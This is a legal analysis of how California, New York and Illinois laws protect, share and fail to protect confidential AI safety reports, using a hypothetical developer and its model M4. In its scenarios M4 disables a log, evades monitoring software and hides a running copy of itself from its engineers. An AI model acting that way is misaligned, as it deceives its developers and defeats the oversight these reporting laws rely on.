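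The letter is a bigger risk for Merrowby, but Merrowby can reduce it. The laws allow a developer to amend an incident report, and an amended report is as exempt as the original. Nothing stops a company from supplementing a risk summary in the same way. Merrowby would therefore be safer filing its answer through the secure portal as a supplement to the April summary and keeping the covering email short. Officials could also ask their questions by telephone, which creates no document for anyone to request, but the next analyst would then have no record of the answer.

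The 24-hour warning about an imminent risk of death or serious injury may go to a city police department. The California and New York exemptions cover only incident reports submitted to the agency that runs the reporting system, and the Illinois exemption covers only reports submitted to the state's emergency agency or Attorney General. A warning that Merrowby sent to the police would be an ordinary police record, although the police could usually withhold it under a law enforcement exemption while they dealt with the danger.

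New York and Illinois require ownership statements in which a privately held company must list everyone who owns, or in the previous five years owned, at least 5 percent of it. A publicly traded company need only list owners of at least 50 percent. Neither state gives these statements a special exemption. The New York State Senate's *§ 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, and Illinois has the same rule. That rule governs the published list, so a requester could still ask for a full statement. A private company might argue that its investors' names are confidential business information, but it would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions.

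New York's office can write rules that require more information than the act does. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, this may include information about the period after an incident and copies of companies' safety frameworks. The exemption does not clearly cover reports required only by a rule, even though a full account of what went wrong at Merrowby would be more sensitive than the short statement it had to file within 72 hours. The office could avoid this problem by making the full account part of the incident report.

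California may face the same question soon. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reported in September that the governor had ordered new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he vetoed two years earlier. If those rules lead companies to send the state new kinds of documents, the existing exemption will not automatically cover them, and the governor cannot amend the statute by order. If the legislature adopts the wider incident reporting that the state recommended in November, it will also have to extend the exemption to cover those reports.

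In the meantime, companies need to check which office they are writing to. California's Department of Technology, which advises the legislature on whether the law's definitions need updating, collects comments through an online form. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department tells people not to put confidential or proprietary information in the form and directs them to Cal OES to file incident reports and summaries.

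### An exemption does not forbid release

The special exemptions, like most of the ordinary ones, seem to allow officials to withhold records without requiring them to. A duty of secrecy would prevent officials from releasing the records at all. California's covered records are "exempt from the California Public Records Act", while New York's and Illinois's are "exempt from disclosure" under their public records laws.

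The Illinois AI act added an entry for AI safety records to the state's list of exemptions, but the entry refers only to information "exempt from disclosure". Other entries use stronger words. One covers business information "prohibited from disclosure" under a law on leftover paint, and another covers information "prohibited from being disclosed" under a law on digital assets. The list is not entirely consistent, so the difference doesn't prove what legislators intended, but a company would struggle to persuade a court that "exempt" and "prohibited" mean the same thing.

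The three laws contain something close to a duty of secrecy for internal-use risk summaries. Officials in California and Illinois must take "all necessary precautions" to limit access to these summaries to staff with a specific need to know. New York requires "all reasonable precautions" and refers to staff "authorized to know", which seems to give the office more freedom to decide who may see them. An official in any of the three states who posted Merrowby's summary online would almost certainly violate this rule.

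No equivalent rule covers incident reports. The difference would matter if Cal OES decided to publish both documents and Merrowby sued to stop it. For the summary, Merrowby could cite the duty to limit access as a law that prohibits release. For the incident report, it would have to find a prohibition elsewhere, perhaps in trade secret law, though the Amgen case left that option uncertain.

The state's website may give companies a different impression. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page says that developers and members of the public can "confidentially submit" both incident reports and summaries, but SB 53 uses that phrase only for the summaries. The exemption allows Cal OES to keep its promise about incident reports, but the promise alone does not make it illegal to release Merrowby's report.

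An emergency agency has good reasons to want this freedom. If a model had helped someone make a dangerous virus, Cal OES might need to tell hospitals what to look for, and a strict ban on disclosure could slow the warning. The legislatures could have banned release except in emergencies. Instead, the laws leave the decision to release an incident report mostly to officials' judgment, and none of the three sets a penalty for an official who makes that decision badly.

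### Reports from employees

For covered employees, secrecy mainly protects their careers. Anyone, including Merrowby, can make a public records request, so without an exemption Merrowby could ask the Attorney General for any complaints about itself and try to work out who wrote them. California's exemption lets the Attorney General refuse. Illinois's exemption should do the same if courts overlook its incorrect section number.

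*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the think tank Institute for Law & AI, criticizes the law because its channels for reporting to the state "do not have any requirements for anonymity or confidentiality". That is true of SB 53 itself, but an older California law fills part of the gap. SB 53 lets covered employees use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, and the older law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, requires officials to "hold in confidence" what a caller tells them, including the names of the caller and the employer. Unlike the exemption, this is a true duty of secrecy, but it applies only during the initial review of the call and only to information that comes through the hotline. An employee who writes a letter to the Attorney General instead may not be covered.

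It can also be hard to know who is a covered employee. SB 53 defines the term as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI notes that this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few people on a safety team who deal with catastrophic risk. Other employees can still report violations of the law under California's general whistleblower statute, but the special exemption for covered employee reports would not apply to them, or to the contractors AI companies often hire to test their models. The ordinary exemption for complaints to the Attorney General would probably cover most of these reports and is a reasonable substitute, but an engineer would need a lawyer to explain which protection she had.

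New York's act protects information less reliably. A Merrowby employee could use the public channel to report a critical safety incident, and that report would be exempt. But a letter warning the office that an incident was likely would have no special exemption, because no incident would have happened yet.

California and Illinois also require large developers to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. These reports are not government records, so nobody can request them from the state. But the Institute for Law & AI warns that companies can probably identify many anonymous reporters, especially if only a small group has access to the channel, and that SB 53 does not expressly stop them from trying.

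### Redactions in published documents

The exemptions apply to documents in the state's files. A separate rule lets developers redact parts of the safety frameworks and transparency reports they must publish. The rule is almost identical in all three states, as a comparison of SB 53 with Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* shows. A redaction must be "necessary" to protect trade secrets, security or safety, or to comply with another law. The company must describe the redaction's "character and justification" and keep the redacted text for five years.

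Suppose that Merrowby's framework includes three paragraphs on how it monitors M4. The company blacks them out and adds the note "Description of monitoring software, removed to protect cybersecurity." The note probably satisfies the rule, but a reader cannot tell whether the paragraphs describe an excellent system or one with a serious flaw. A company has to describe a redaction only as far as the reason for the redaction permits, so the note can be even vaguer if more detail would reveal what Merrowby is trying to protect.

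Redactions must be "necessary", so Merrowby could not properly remove a paragraph just because it was embarrassing. But the company makes the first decision about what to redact, and usually the only one. Nobody reviews a developer's redactions before publication, and readers cannot challenge them in court as they could an agency's. A public records request would not help either, because the company does not have to file the full version with the state.

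The Attorney General is the government official most likely to check a company's redactions. In each state, the Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant" document, and a framework with unnecessary redactions arguably does not comply. This is hard to prove without seeing the hidden text. None of the three laws gives officials a right to inspect that text whenever they want, so the Attorney General would have to use general investigative powers. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Department of Justice, 2026) describes one use of those powers, a subpoena served on September 29 in an investigation into incidents involving OpenAI's models. That investigation was not about redactions, but a similar subpoena could require a company to hand over the hidden text it had kept.

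The five-year rule is useful in practice because it preserves evidence for investigations that start late, but it does not say when the five years begin. If the Attorney General obtained Merrowby's missing paragraphs, California's special exemption would not cover them, and their confidentiality would depend on the ordinary exemption for investigations.

The redaction rule does not apply to incident reports or internal-use risk summaries, because the company files those with the state and does not publish them. Merrowby therefore has no express right to redact the monitoring gap in its April summary, but it has little need for one because it decides what goes into the summary.

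### The Illinois audit

Only Illinois, of the three states, requires someone outside the company to read the hidden text. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The audit covers the part of the act on frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The auditor can ask whether a company's redactions were necessary, which no official in the three states routinely does. The duty to report incidents is in another part of the act, so the auditor does not have to decide whether Merrowby should have reported the logging episodes.

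The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor's report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also list the people who worked on the audit and describe the kind of information they reviewed.

The auditor then gives the report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website. The developer sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and the Attorney General. Those officials may also ask for access to the report, but "with redactions" on the same grounds as before. The act therefore entitles the state to no more of the audit report than the public can read online. The developer keeps the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus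 five years.

This is odd, because Illinois trusts the same agency with unredacted internal-use risk summaries. Suppose an auditor finds in 2028 that Merrowby ran M4 for ten weeks without the log checks it had promised in its framework. Merrowby could justify hiding the technical details of how M4 disabled the log, but hiding the finding would be much harder to justify, since a company's failure to follow its own framework is not a trade secret and rarely helps an attacker. If Merrowby hid the finding anyway, officials would see only a blacked-out passage and a short explanation. They might not be able to ask the auditor about it, because the act lets a developer impose confidentiality requirements and makes no express exception for conversations with the state.

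Even if the state has no right to receive unredacted audit reports, the special exemption for them matters when a company hands one over voluntarily or the Attorney General obtains one in an investigation. Merrowby might show officials the full report to end their suspicions, and the exemption lets it do so without giving the press a right to the same document. The exemption for auditors' notes and working papers has a similar purpose, although there may be few notes to protect if the developer has banned note-taking.

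An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to the digests that CalMatters collected. The auditor would have sent a high-level summary directly to the Attorney General within 30 days and would have had to present the outcome fairly. The summary would have been exempt from public records requests. Lawmakers later removed both the audits and that exemption. In Illinois, the audited company publishes the summary itself, and everyone can read it.

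## Does a report stay protected when it is shared with others?

A report keeps only part of its protection when a state shares it. Each of the three AI laws exempts reports only from requests under its own state's public records law, and any other government applies its own records law to the copy it receives. A federal agency could probably withhold the valuable technical passages as confidential business information, while another state might have to release more. The exemptions are little help in a lawsuit, because they are not grounds for refusing a subpoena. Congress has created schemes that keep a document confidential when one government shares it with another, but it did not design them for AI safety reports.

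### What each state may pass on

Officials in all three states may share incident reports with other parts of government, but they never have to.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | May share | May share | May share |
| Internal-use risk summaries | Not mentioned | May share | Not mentioned |
| Covered employee reports | May share | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
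| Possible recipients | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
| Risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security | Must "strongly consider" | "May consider" | Must "strongly consider" |
| Separate exemption for the shared copy | No | Yes, under New York's records law | No |

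The New York State Legislature gave its office the most freedom to share reports, since "other governmental entities" could include a city, another state or a federal agency. California's clause, which the legal research site Counsel Stack reproduces, lists specific recipients, and the Illinois General Assembly adopted nearly the same list. Neither list mentions other states, and "appropriate state agencies" most naturally means the state's own.

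California officials must "strongly consider" the risks before sharing a report, but they may then share it even if it contains Merrowby's trade secrets. New York's officials need not consider those risks, and the act gives them several reasons to share, such as the severity of an incident and the need to coordinate with other agencies. None of the three laws requires the sender to tell the company, remove sensitive passages or obtain a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

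California and Illinois officials are probably not allowed to pass on internal-use risk summaries. Both states' laws list what officials may send, and neither list includes the summaries. Both laws also require officials to limit access to personnel with a specific need to know. A federal security analyst might have such a need, and neither law specifies whose personnel qualify. But a cautious lawyer at Cal OES would probably ask for Merrowby's consent before sending the April summary anywhere.

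New York's separate exemption for shared copies does not contain the doubtful section number that makes the main exemption for summaries unclear. If the office sent Merrowby's summary to the state's Attorney General, the Attorney General's copy might therefore have clearer protection than the original.

New York gives more protection to its cities' cyberattack reports than to reports made under the RAISE Act. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 711-C*, officials may share the cyberattack reports with federal law enforcement and homeland security agencies, and the exemption also covers related reviews, recommendations and guidance. The RAISE Act has no such clause, so an analyst's covering memo to another agency would have to rely on the ordinary exemptions.

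### One report, three recipients

Suppose in May 2027 M4 hides a running copy of itself from Merrowby's engineers for two days, and Merrowby decides this is a critical safety incident. The company files the same report in all three states, explaining how M4 got past the monitoring software and mentioning the new training method. New York's office sends copies to the attorney general of Washington State and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Cal OES sends a copy to a committee of the California Legislature.

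New York's office will refuse a reporter's request for the report. But one state cannot override another's records law, so New York's legislature cannot tell officials in Washington State how to answer a request under theirs, and the RAISE Act contains no such instruction. Congress can override state records laws, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme.

**The copy in Washington State** is subject to the state's Public Records Act. The act exempts details that reveal specific weaknesses in public or private computer networks, which would probably keep the explanation of how M4 evaded the monitoring secret, but not the fact that M4 hid a copy of itself. Merrowby could claim that the training method is a trade secret, but after the Lyft decision it would also have to meet the state's strict test for blocking release. The attorney general may warn the company before releasing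 anything but usually does not have to.

New York could ask Washington's attorney general for a written promise of secrecy before sending the report. The promise would make careless handling less likely, but Washington's courts, like California's, have held that an agency's promise cannot override the records act. A written promise can be more useful to the sender, because under California's act an agency does not waive an exemption by giving a record to another government agency that agrees to keep it confidential. Cal OES should therefore get that agreement, if only to protect its own copy.

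**The copy at the California Legislature** is subject to the Legislative Open Records Act instead of the California Public Records Act. That act exempts records that other state or federal laws exempt from disclosure. Merrowby would argue that SB 53 is one of those laws. A requester could reply that SB 53 names only the California Public Records Act and that courts must read limits on access narrowly. Merrowby probably has the better argument, because lawmakers are unlikely to have meant a report to become public just because Cal OES sent it to them. A more practical risk is that a legislator reads from the report at a public hearing.

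Copies held by the other two legislatures, New York's and Illinois's, are better protected. New York's records law requires its legislature to release only certain listed kinds of records, and the RAISE Act also exempts the shared copy. Illinois's records law covers its legislature, but the AI exemption applies to any incident report "submitted to the Agency or the Attorney General", no matter which part of the state government holds a copy.

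The copy at CISA is subject to the federal Freedom of Information Act. Exemption 4 is the most relevant part of the act. It covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a "person". The act's definition of a person excludes federal agencies but not states, so a report from New York can qualify.

The US Supreme Court made this exemption easier to use in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the *Argus Leader*, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money each store received from the food stamp program. Since 1974, many courts had asked whether release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm, and the newspaper won at trial under that test. The Supreme Court rejected the test and held that business information is confidential at least when its owner normally keeps it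 private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is essential. Three justices would still have required some genuine harm to the owner's business.

Under this test, Merrowby would therefore not have to prove that a rival could profit from the report. It would help if CISA assured New York in writing that it would keep the report private. However, under a 2016 amendment, a federal agency must also foresee harm to an interest that the exemption protects in order to withhold a record, and judges have disagreed about what that requires for business information.

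The exemption's biggest weakness for Merrowby is the word "commercial". In a 2023 case about companies that supplied a drug for federal executions, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia held that information is not commercial merely because its release could hurt a company's business. The training method is clearly commercial, but the bare fact that M4 deceived its engineers might not be. Merrowby could cite an older case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), in which the same court let the regulator withhold an industry group's reports on safety problems at nuclear plants.

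Federal law gives companies a clearer way to stop a release than California law does. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority, and the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that a company can challenge a planned release in court. But Merrowby can stop a release only if it learns of the plan in time. A 1987 executive order requires agencies to notify whoever supplied confidential business information before releasing it, and it counts state governments as suppliers. CISA might therefore notify New York's office instead of Merrowby, and the RAISE Act doesn't require the office to forward the notice.

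### Protected critical infrastructure information

Merrowby could also give information to CISA directly. Under the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, a company can voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for protection. If the department accepts the request, the information is exempt from the federal Freedom of Information Act. The department may share it with state and local governments, which may not release it under their own records laws. If the company submitted the information in good faith, no one may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year.

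It is uncertain whether a report about M4 would qualify. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health. The federal government classes information technology as a critical infrastructure sector, but that does not make every company's research network vital. Merrowby would have a stronger case if power companies relied on M4. The submission must also be voluntary, meaning the department has not used its own legal powers to compel it. A state's reporting requirement does not by itself make the submission involuntary.

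In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Court of Appeal held that a county could not withhold a map under federal law just because it had submitted the map to the Department of Homeland Security. The map was a detailed digital record of the county's land parcels, which the county sold under restrictive terms. An open-government group, now called the First Amendment Coalition, requested it under California's records act. The department had accepted the map as protected, and the county argued that federal law therefore forbade its release. The court disagreed because the federal ban covers information that a state or local government *receives* from the department. The county's own copy remained subject to the state's records act. The court then applied the state's balancing test and found that the public interest favored disclosure.

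By the same reasoning, neither Cal OES nor Merrowby could protect Merrowby's incident report by sending a copy to the department. Only a copy that came to Cal OES from the department would have federal protection. Merrowby could still send the details of the monitoring gap to CISA, let CISA pass them to the states, and keep its required state filing short. But the states' attorneys general could not then use the protected copy directly in a civil penalty case unless Merrowby agreed. Otherwise, they would have to obtain the evidence independently, which the federal act allows.

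### A channel for financial regulators

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential AI safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York could start this easily because its new AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services. Sharing would help states without a frontier AI law, which receive no required filings about unreleased internal models and may learn of a danger only if another government warns them. Narayan points out that most of the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of such a model, which OpenAI had built for internal research.

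One existing platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which state regulators use to license mortgage lenders, money transmitters and other financial companies. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* gives documents in the system strong protection. Confidentiality requirements that applied to a document before it entered the system still apply, and financial regulators can share the document without losing them. The public cannot get it through a federal or state records request, and parties to private lawsuits generally cannot subpoena it. The federal statute overrides any state records law that gives less protection. If Merrowby's incident report qualified, a reporter could not obtain it from a financial regulator in Washington State.

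The protection fits AI safety reports poorly because it covers sharing only with officials who oversee mortgages or financial services. That excludes Cal OES, Illinois's emergency agency and most attorneys general. The report would reach the office that licenses mortgage lenders, but staff there could not rely on the federal statute if they forwarded it to emergency officials. In 2015 Congress added regulators of financial services to what had been a list of mortgage regulators, and it could add AI safety officials through new legislation.

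The federal statute also preserves existing confidentiality requirements, but New York does not clearly require its office to keep incident reports confidential. A requester could argue that federal law has nothing to preserve, because an exemption that officials can choose not to apply is not a requirement. The argument is weaker for internal-use risk summaries, because the office must take reasonable precautions to limit access to them.

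Those precautions can give too many agencies access to a report. NMLS's *MSB Call Report Information Sharing*, which covers financial reports from money services businesses, states that the data will be "available to all state regulators". That may be sensible for a money transmitter's accounts, but dozens of agencies do not need to know about a gap in Merrowby's monitoring. New York would have to restrict access report by report, if only because each additional reader makes theft more likely.

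The proposal is therefore most promising as a way for New York to send selected risk summaries to financial regulators elsewhere. New York would receive little in return, because California and Illinois would probably have to amend their sharing clauses before their agencies could share similar information.

### Subpoenas, protective orders and sealing

Suppose the hidden copy of M4 corrupted a hospital's patient records, and the hospital sues Merrowby. The hospital's lawyers will want the incident report. In discovery, each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, and it can use a subpoena to demand them from anyone else. California's records act expressly leaves these rights unchanged. An exemption applies only to public records requests. To keep a relevant document out of discovery, its holder usually needs a privilege, which is a legal right to refuse to provide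 evidence.

The hospital may not need the state's help. It can ask Merrowby for the company's copy of the report, along with the engineers' emails and activity logs. The exemption in SB 53 does not apply to documents in a company's files.

If the hospital subpoenas Cal OES anyway, the agency can claim California's privilege for official information, which covers information that a public employee acquired in confidence. The agency can refuse to disclose the information if a statute forbids disclosure. Otherwise, the judge weighs the need for secrecy against the need for the evidence. SB 53 does not clearly forbid the release of incident reports, so the judge would probably have to weigh those two needs. Cal OES would have a better argument for withholding internal-use risk summaries, since SB 53 requires it to limit access to them.

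Merrowby can claim the trade secret privilege. In *Bridgestone/Firestone v. Superior Court* (1992), people suing over a tire failure wanted the formula for the rubber. The California Court of Appeal said the company must first show that the information is a trade secret. The other side must then show that it reasonably needs the information to prove its case, after which the company can try to show that a protective order would not protect the secret well enough. The plaintiffs did not get the formula because they had not shown why they needed it. The hospital would probably get the account of how M4 evaded monitoring, which is central to its claim, but not the cheaper training method.

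In a protective order, a judge limits who can see a document and what they can do with it. The judge might let only the hospital's outside lawyers and an approved expert read Merrowby's report, forbid them to use it for anything but the lawsuit, and require them to destroy their copies afterward. Anyone who breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court. These orders work fairly well while the two sides are exchanging documents, most of which never become part of the court's public file.

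A report is harder to keep secret once a lawyer files it as evidence. A California judge can seal it only after finding that an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access, that disclosure would probably harm that interest, and that no less restrictive measure would protect it. The judge must also seal as little as possible, and cannot seal the report just because both sides agree to it. Merrowby could probably persuade a judge to seal the paragraph on its monitoring software if attackers could still use it, but would have much more trouble sealing the fact that M4 had deceived its engineers.

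The same rules would apply if California's Attorney General sued Merrowby for submitting the report late. The report would be an important exhibit, so the lawsuit could make public some of what the exemption had kept secret. A settlement before either side filed the report in court could avoid this.

### Reporting under a federal rule

The option to follow a designated federal standard instead of a state's own rules may be of limited use for now, because Congress had not enacted a comprehensive AI framework as of September 2026. That is when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* discussed these provisions. A designation would change both who holds the reports and which law protects them.

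In California, Cal OES might not receive a copy of an incident report filed with a federal agency. Public access to the report would then depend on the federal Freedom of Information Act. If the agency later sent Cal OES a copy, the special exemption might not cover it, because it protects reports submitted to Cal OES "pursuant to this section" of SB 53. The company would still have to file its internal-use risk summaries with the state, because a different section requires them.

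New York avoids this uncertainty by requiring the developer to give the state its own copy. That requirement is in the same section as the exemption, so the copy should be exempt under New York law. A reporter could still ask the federal agency for the original.

Illinois's version is the broadest because it lets a developer comply with the whole act by following a federal rule, to the extent that the rule covers the same requirements. The state might then receive neither incident reports nor risk summaries. But Illinois will designate a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits at least roughly equivalent to those Illinois requires.

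In all three states, a developer that fails to meet the designated federal rule also violates state law. Proving a violation could be awkward for California or Illinois, because their Attorneys General might have to request the missing or misleading report from a federal agency or subpoena the company.

Congress might go further and take over some of the states' role. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would require incident reports and independent audits and override state law in three areas, according to *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If state incident reporting were one of those areas, the confidentiality of new reports would depend mainly on what Congress wrote. Congress can give reports broad protection, as it did in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which exempts the reports it requires from federal,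 state and local records laws and bars their use as evidence and their discovery in lawsuits. A federal AI law without such a clause would leave developers to argue, passage by passage, over what counts as confidential commercial information.

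## What would happen if a confidential report leaked or was stolen?

If a thief copied Merrowby's April summary from a state agency's computers, no breach notification law would require the agency to tell Merrowby. All three states' laws cover personal data, such as Social Security numbers, but not business secrets. Merrowby could sue a competitor that used the stolen training method, but it would have little chance of recovering its losses from the state.

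A report could get out in four ways. A records officer could release it by mistake, perhaps by attaching the wrong file to an email. An official could leak it deliberately, for money or out of conscience. An intruder could break into the agency's network. Or the breach could happen at an outside firm, such as a contractor that runs the agency's portal or an auditor that has read the company's files.

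An analyst short of time might also make a newer kind of mistake and paste the summary into a public chatbot to get the main points. If one of Merrowby's competitors ran the chatbot, the training method would then be on that competitor's servers. The California Department of Technology's *Information Security Incident Response and Reporting* (2026), a manual for state agencies, lists "entering confidential data into publicly accessible AI tools" among the incidents that agencies must report.

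### What the agencies must do to protect reports

Officials who hold internal-use risk summaries must limit which staff can read them and protect them from unauthorized access. New York requires only reasonable precautions, so its office could defend itself after a theft by showing that its security was reasonable. Cal OES must take all necessary precautions, so it would have to argue that any precaution that failed or was missing was not necessary. In Illinois, the duty applies to both the Attorney General and the emergency agency.

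The duty applies less clearly to incident reports. All three laws apply it to "any reports related to internal use of frontier models". On a plain reading, that includes an incident report about M4, since Merrowby uses that model only internally. A court might read the phrase more narrowly because it comes directly after the rule on submitting summaries. A report of an incident that involved only customers' use of a released model seems to fall outside the duty, although it could help an attacker just as much.

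None of the three laws sets a technical standard, such as encryption or a limit on the number of copies. None requires the agency to tell a developer about a breach, and none penalizes an agency or official for poor security. The penalties in the Illinois General Assembly's act, for example, apply only to developers.

General rules on government cybersecurity fill some of these gaps. The California Department of Technology requires each state agency to keep a written incident response plan and rehearse it every year. But agencies outside the governor's direct authority can choose whether to follow this requirement. These probably include the office of California's Attorney General, who is separately elected and receives reports from AI companies' safety staff.

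A newer New York law, set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. State Technology Law Section 210*, directs the state's technology office to issue standards on protecting systems, managing vulnerabilities and securely deleting data. Agencies must also write incident response plans and, from 2028, rehearse them annually. However, the law defines a breach only in terms of personal information and gives nobody a right to sue. The Department of Financial Services, which will house the new AI office, requires the companies it licenses, such as banks and insurers, to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, but this rule doesn't apply to the department itself.

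### A theft from Cal OES, step by step

Suppose that on Monday, May 3, 2027, an intruder copies Merrowby's summary from Cal OES. Staff notice on Thursday. Merrowby's engineers do not expect to close the gap in the company's monitoring until June.

Cal OES must immediately open a report in the state's incident system, which alerts the Office of Information Security, the Highway Patrol's computer crimes unit, and the California Cybersecurity Integration Center. An email or phone call cannot replace this report. The Cybersecurity Integration Center is part of Cal OES, so one of the three bodies checking the response would belong to the agency that lost the file. Cal OES also puts the link to its AI reporting portal on the center's web page.

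Over the following days, Cal OES must preserve evidence and get approval before wiping any affected computer. It must update its report every 48 hours unless the Office of Information Security tells it otherwise. Before closing the case, it must explain the cause and what it has done to prevent another theft. Merrowby could not obtain that explanation through a public records request, because the manual treats everything in the incident system as exempt.

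The manual explicitly requires notifying outsiders only when a breach involves personal information. California's breach law, as printed in LegiScan's *Personal information* (2021), has the same limit. It requires notice when an unauthorized person acquires a username with its password, or someone's name with details such as a Social Security number, a driver's license number or medical information. If the intruder had taken the portal login of a Merrowby employee in California, Cal OES would have to warn that employee about the password but would not have to warn the company about the summary.

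The law requires an agency that holds personal data owned by someone else to notify the owner "immediately following discovery" of a breach. This rule would suit Merrowby well, but it does not cover business secrets. The legislature could extend it to AI safety reports with a short amendment.

The other two states have similar gaps. The New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* requires a state agency to warn affected residents "in the most expedient time possible" but sets no fixed deadline. The Illinois General Assembly's *Personal Information Protection Act* also requires the governor's agencies to report "aggravated computer tampering", even when no personal data is involved. That crime involves disrupting vital government services or creating a strong probability of death or serious injury, so quietly copying one file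 would probably not qualify.

| If a thief takes only business secrets | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials the agency must tell | Office of Information Security, Cybersecurity Integration Center and Highway Patrol | None under the breach law | Chief information security officer and Attorney General, if the intrusion is aggravated computer tampering |
| Deadline | Immediately | None | 72 hours |
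| Duty to tell the developer | No | No | No |

Cal OES is free to call Merrowby anyway. The manual tells agencies to plan for "other situations when notification should be considered", and a sensible official would count this as one. A prompt call might help Merrowby more than any lawsuit, since its engineers could bring the June repair forward or stop running M4 unattended until the repair was done. Before it files, Merrowby could ask each state to promise in writing to notify it of any leak or theft. It would need this promise from all three states, because it sends them the same summary and a thief could steal it from any one of them.

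Breach laws would also do little to protect a whistleblower. If the intruder took a report that named a Merrowby engineer but contained no identification number or other listed data, none of the three laws would require anyone to warn her.

**A breach at a contractor** would lead to much the same result. Since January 2026, businesses have had to notify affected Californians within 30 days, according to Arbatman's *California data breach law tightens with 30-day deadline, raises stakes for companies*. But that law, too, is about personal information, so a contractor that lost only Merrowby's summary would have to tell Cal OES only if its contract or another rule required it. Merrowby would be better placed if its Illinois auditor lost the material, because Merrowby hires the auditor and can require notice and damages in the contract. It can also keep the most sensitive files on its own premises.

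### Is the theft a critical safety incident?

The theft of a two-page summary would almost certainly not be a critical safety incident, because the summary contains no model weights, its theft injures nobody, and no model has deceived its developer. Even if the theft did qualify, the duty to report it would fall on a developer, not on the agency that lost the file.

A theft could lead to an incident later. If the intruder used the monitoring gap to reach M4's weights and someone was injured as a result, Merrowby would have to report the incident.

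A theft by a frontier model could be an unlikely exception. The laws count intangible property as damage, and an autonomous cyberattack by a frontier model is one of the events that can create a catastrophic risk. If a frontier model broke into Cal OES without meaningful human oversight, and the loss of the training method cost Merrowby more than $1 billion, the theft might qualify, and the attacking model's developer would then have to report it. A fall in Merrowby's share price would not count toward the $1 billion, at least in New York and Illinois, whose laws exclude lost equity value.

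### Punishing an official who leaks

An agency can discipline an employee who discloses confidential information without permission, or dismiss them in a serious case. Criminal charges are harder to bring. California makes it a misdemeanor for a public employee to disclose certain confidential information for financial gain, which would not cover an analyst who gave a reporter the passage on M4's activity log out of conscience. New York's ethics code forbids state employees from disclosing confidential information they acquire at work. Illinois's crime of official misconduct can apply to employees who knowingly do something the law forbids, so a prosecutor could cite the duty to protect summaries.

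The federal Trade Secrets Act generally does not cover state employees, such as an analyst at Cal OES, though it can cover a state employee on temporary assignment to a federal agency. If New York's office sent Merrowby's report to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, a CISA official who leaked the training method could face a federal charge that the New York official who sent the report would not face for the same leak.

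State employees can be prosecuted for stealing trade secrets under the federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996. A prosecutor must show, among other things, that the employee meant to benefit someone other than the secret's owner economically and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. An official who sold a secret training method to a competitor could go to prison for up to 10 years, or 15 if the official meant to benefit a foreign government. The act is poorly suited to prosecuting a leak to the press, especially when the leaked passage describes an embarrassing episode and contains no trade secret.

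### Suing the state

The AI laws give Merrowby no new right to sue over a leak. The New York State Legislature ruled out private lawsuits for violations of the RAISE Act but preserved "any rights or remedies under existing law". Illinois did the same. Merrowby would need a claim under an older law and would have to overcome the state's immunity.

A company whose report leaked or was stolen usually could not sue the state for damages in federal court. The US Constitution generally protects states from such claims unless the state consents or Congress validly removes the protection. The Supreme Court rejected Congress's attempts to remove it for patents in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999) and for copyrights in *Allen v. Cooper* (2020). Congress did not clearly try to remove it in the federal trade secrets statute. A federal judge can order state officials to stop an ongoing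 violation of federal law, but this helps little once the secret has been disclosed.

Merrowby would have a better chance in state court, though how much better would depend on how the report got out. California's trade secrets act counts a government agency as a "person", and the state can be liable for wrongs that its employees commit on the job. This could help Merrowby if a records officer emailed the summary to the wrong people. If an official sold the report, the state would argue that the official was acting for private gain and not doing the state's work. A trade secret claim would be weaker still if an intruder stole the file, because Cal OES would not have disclosed anything.

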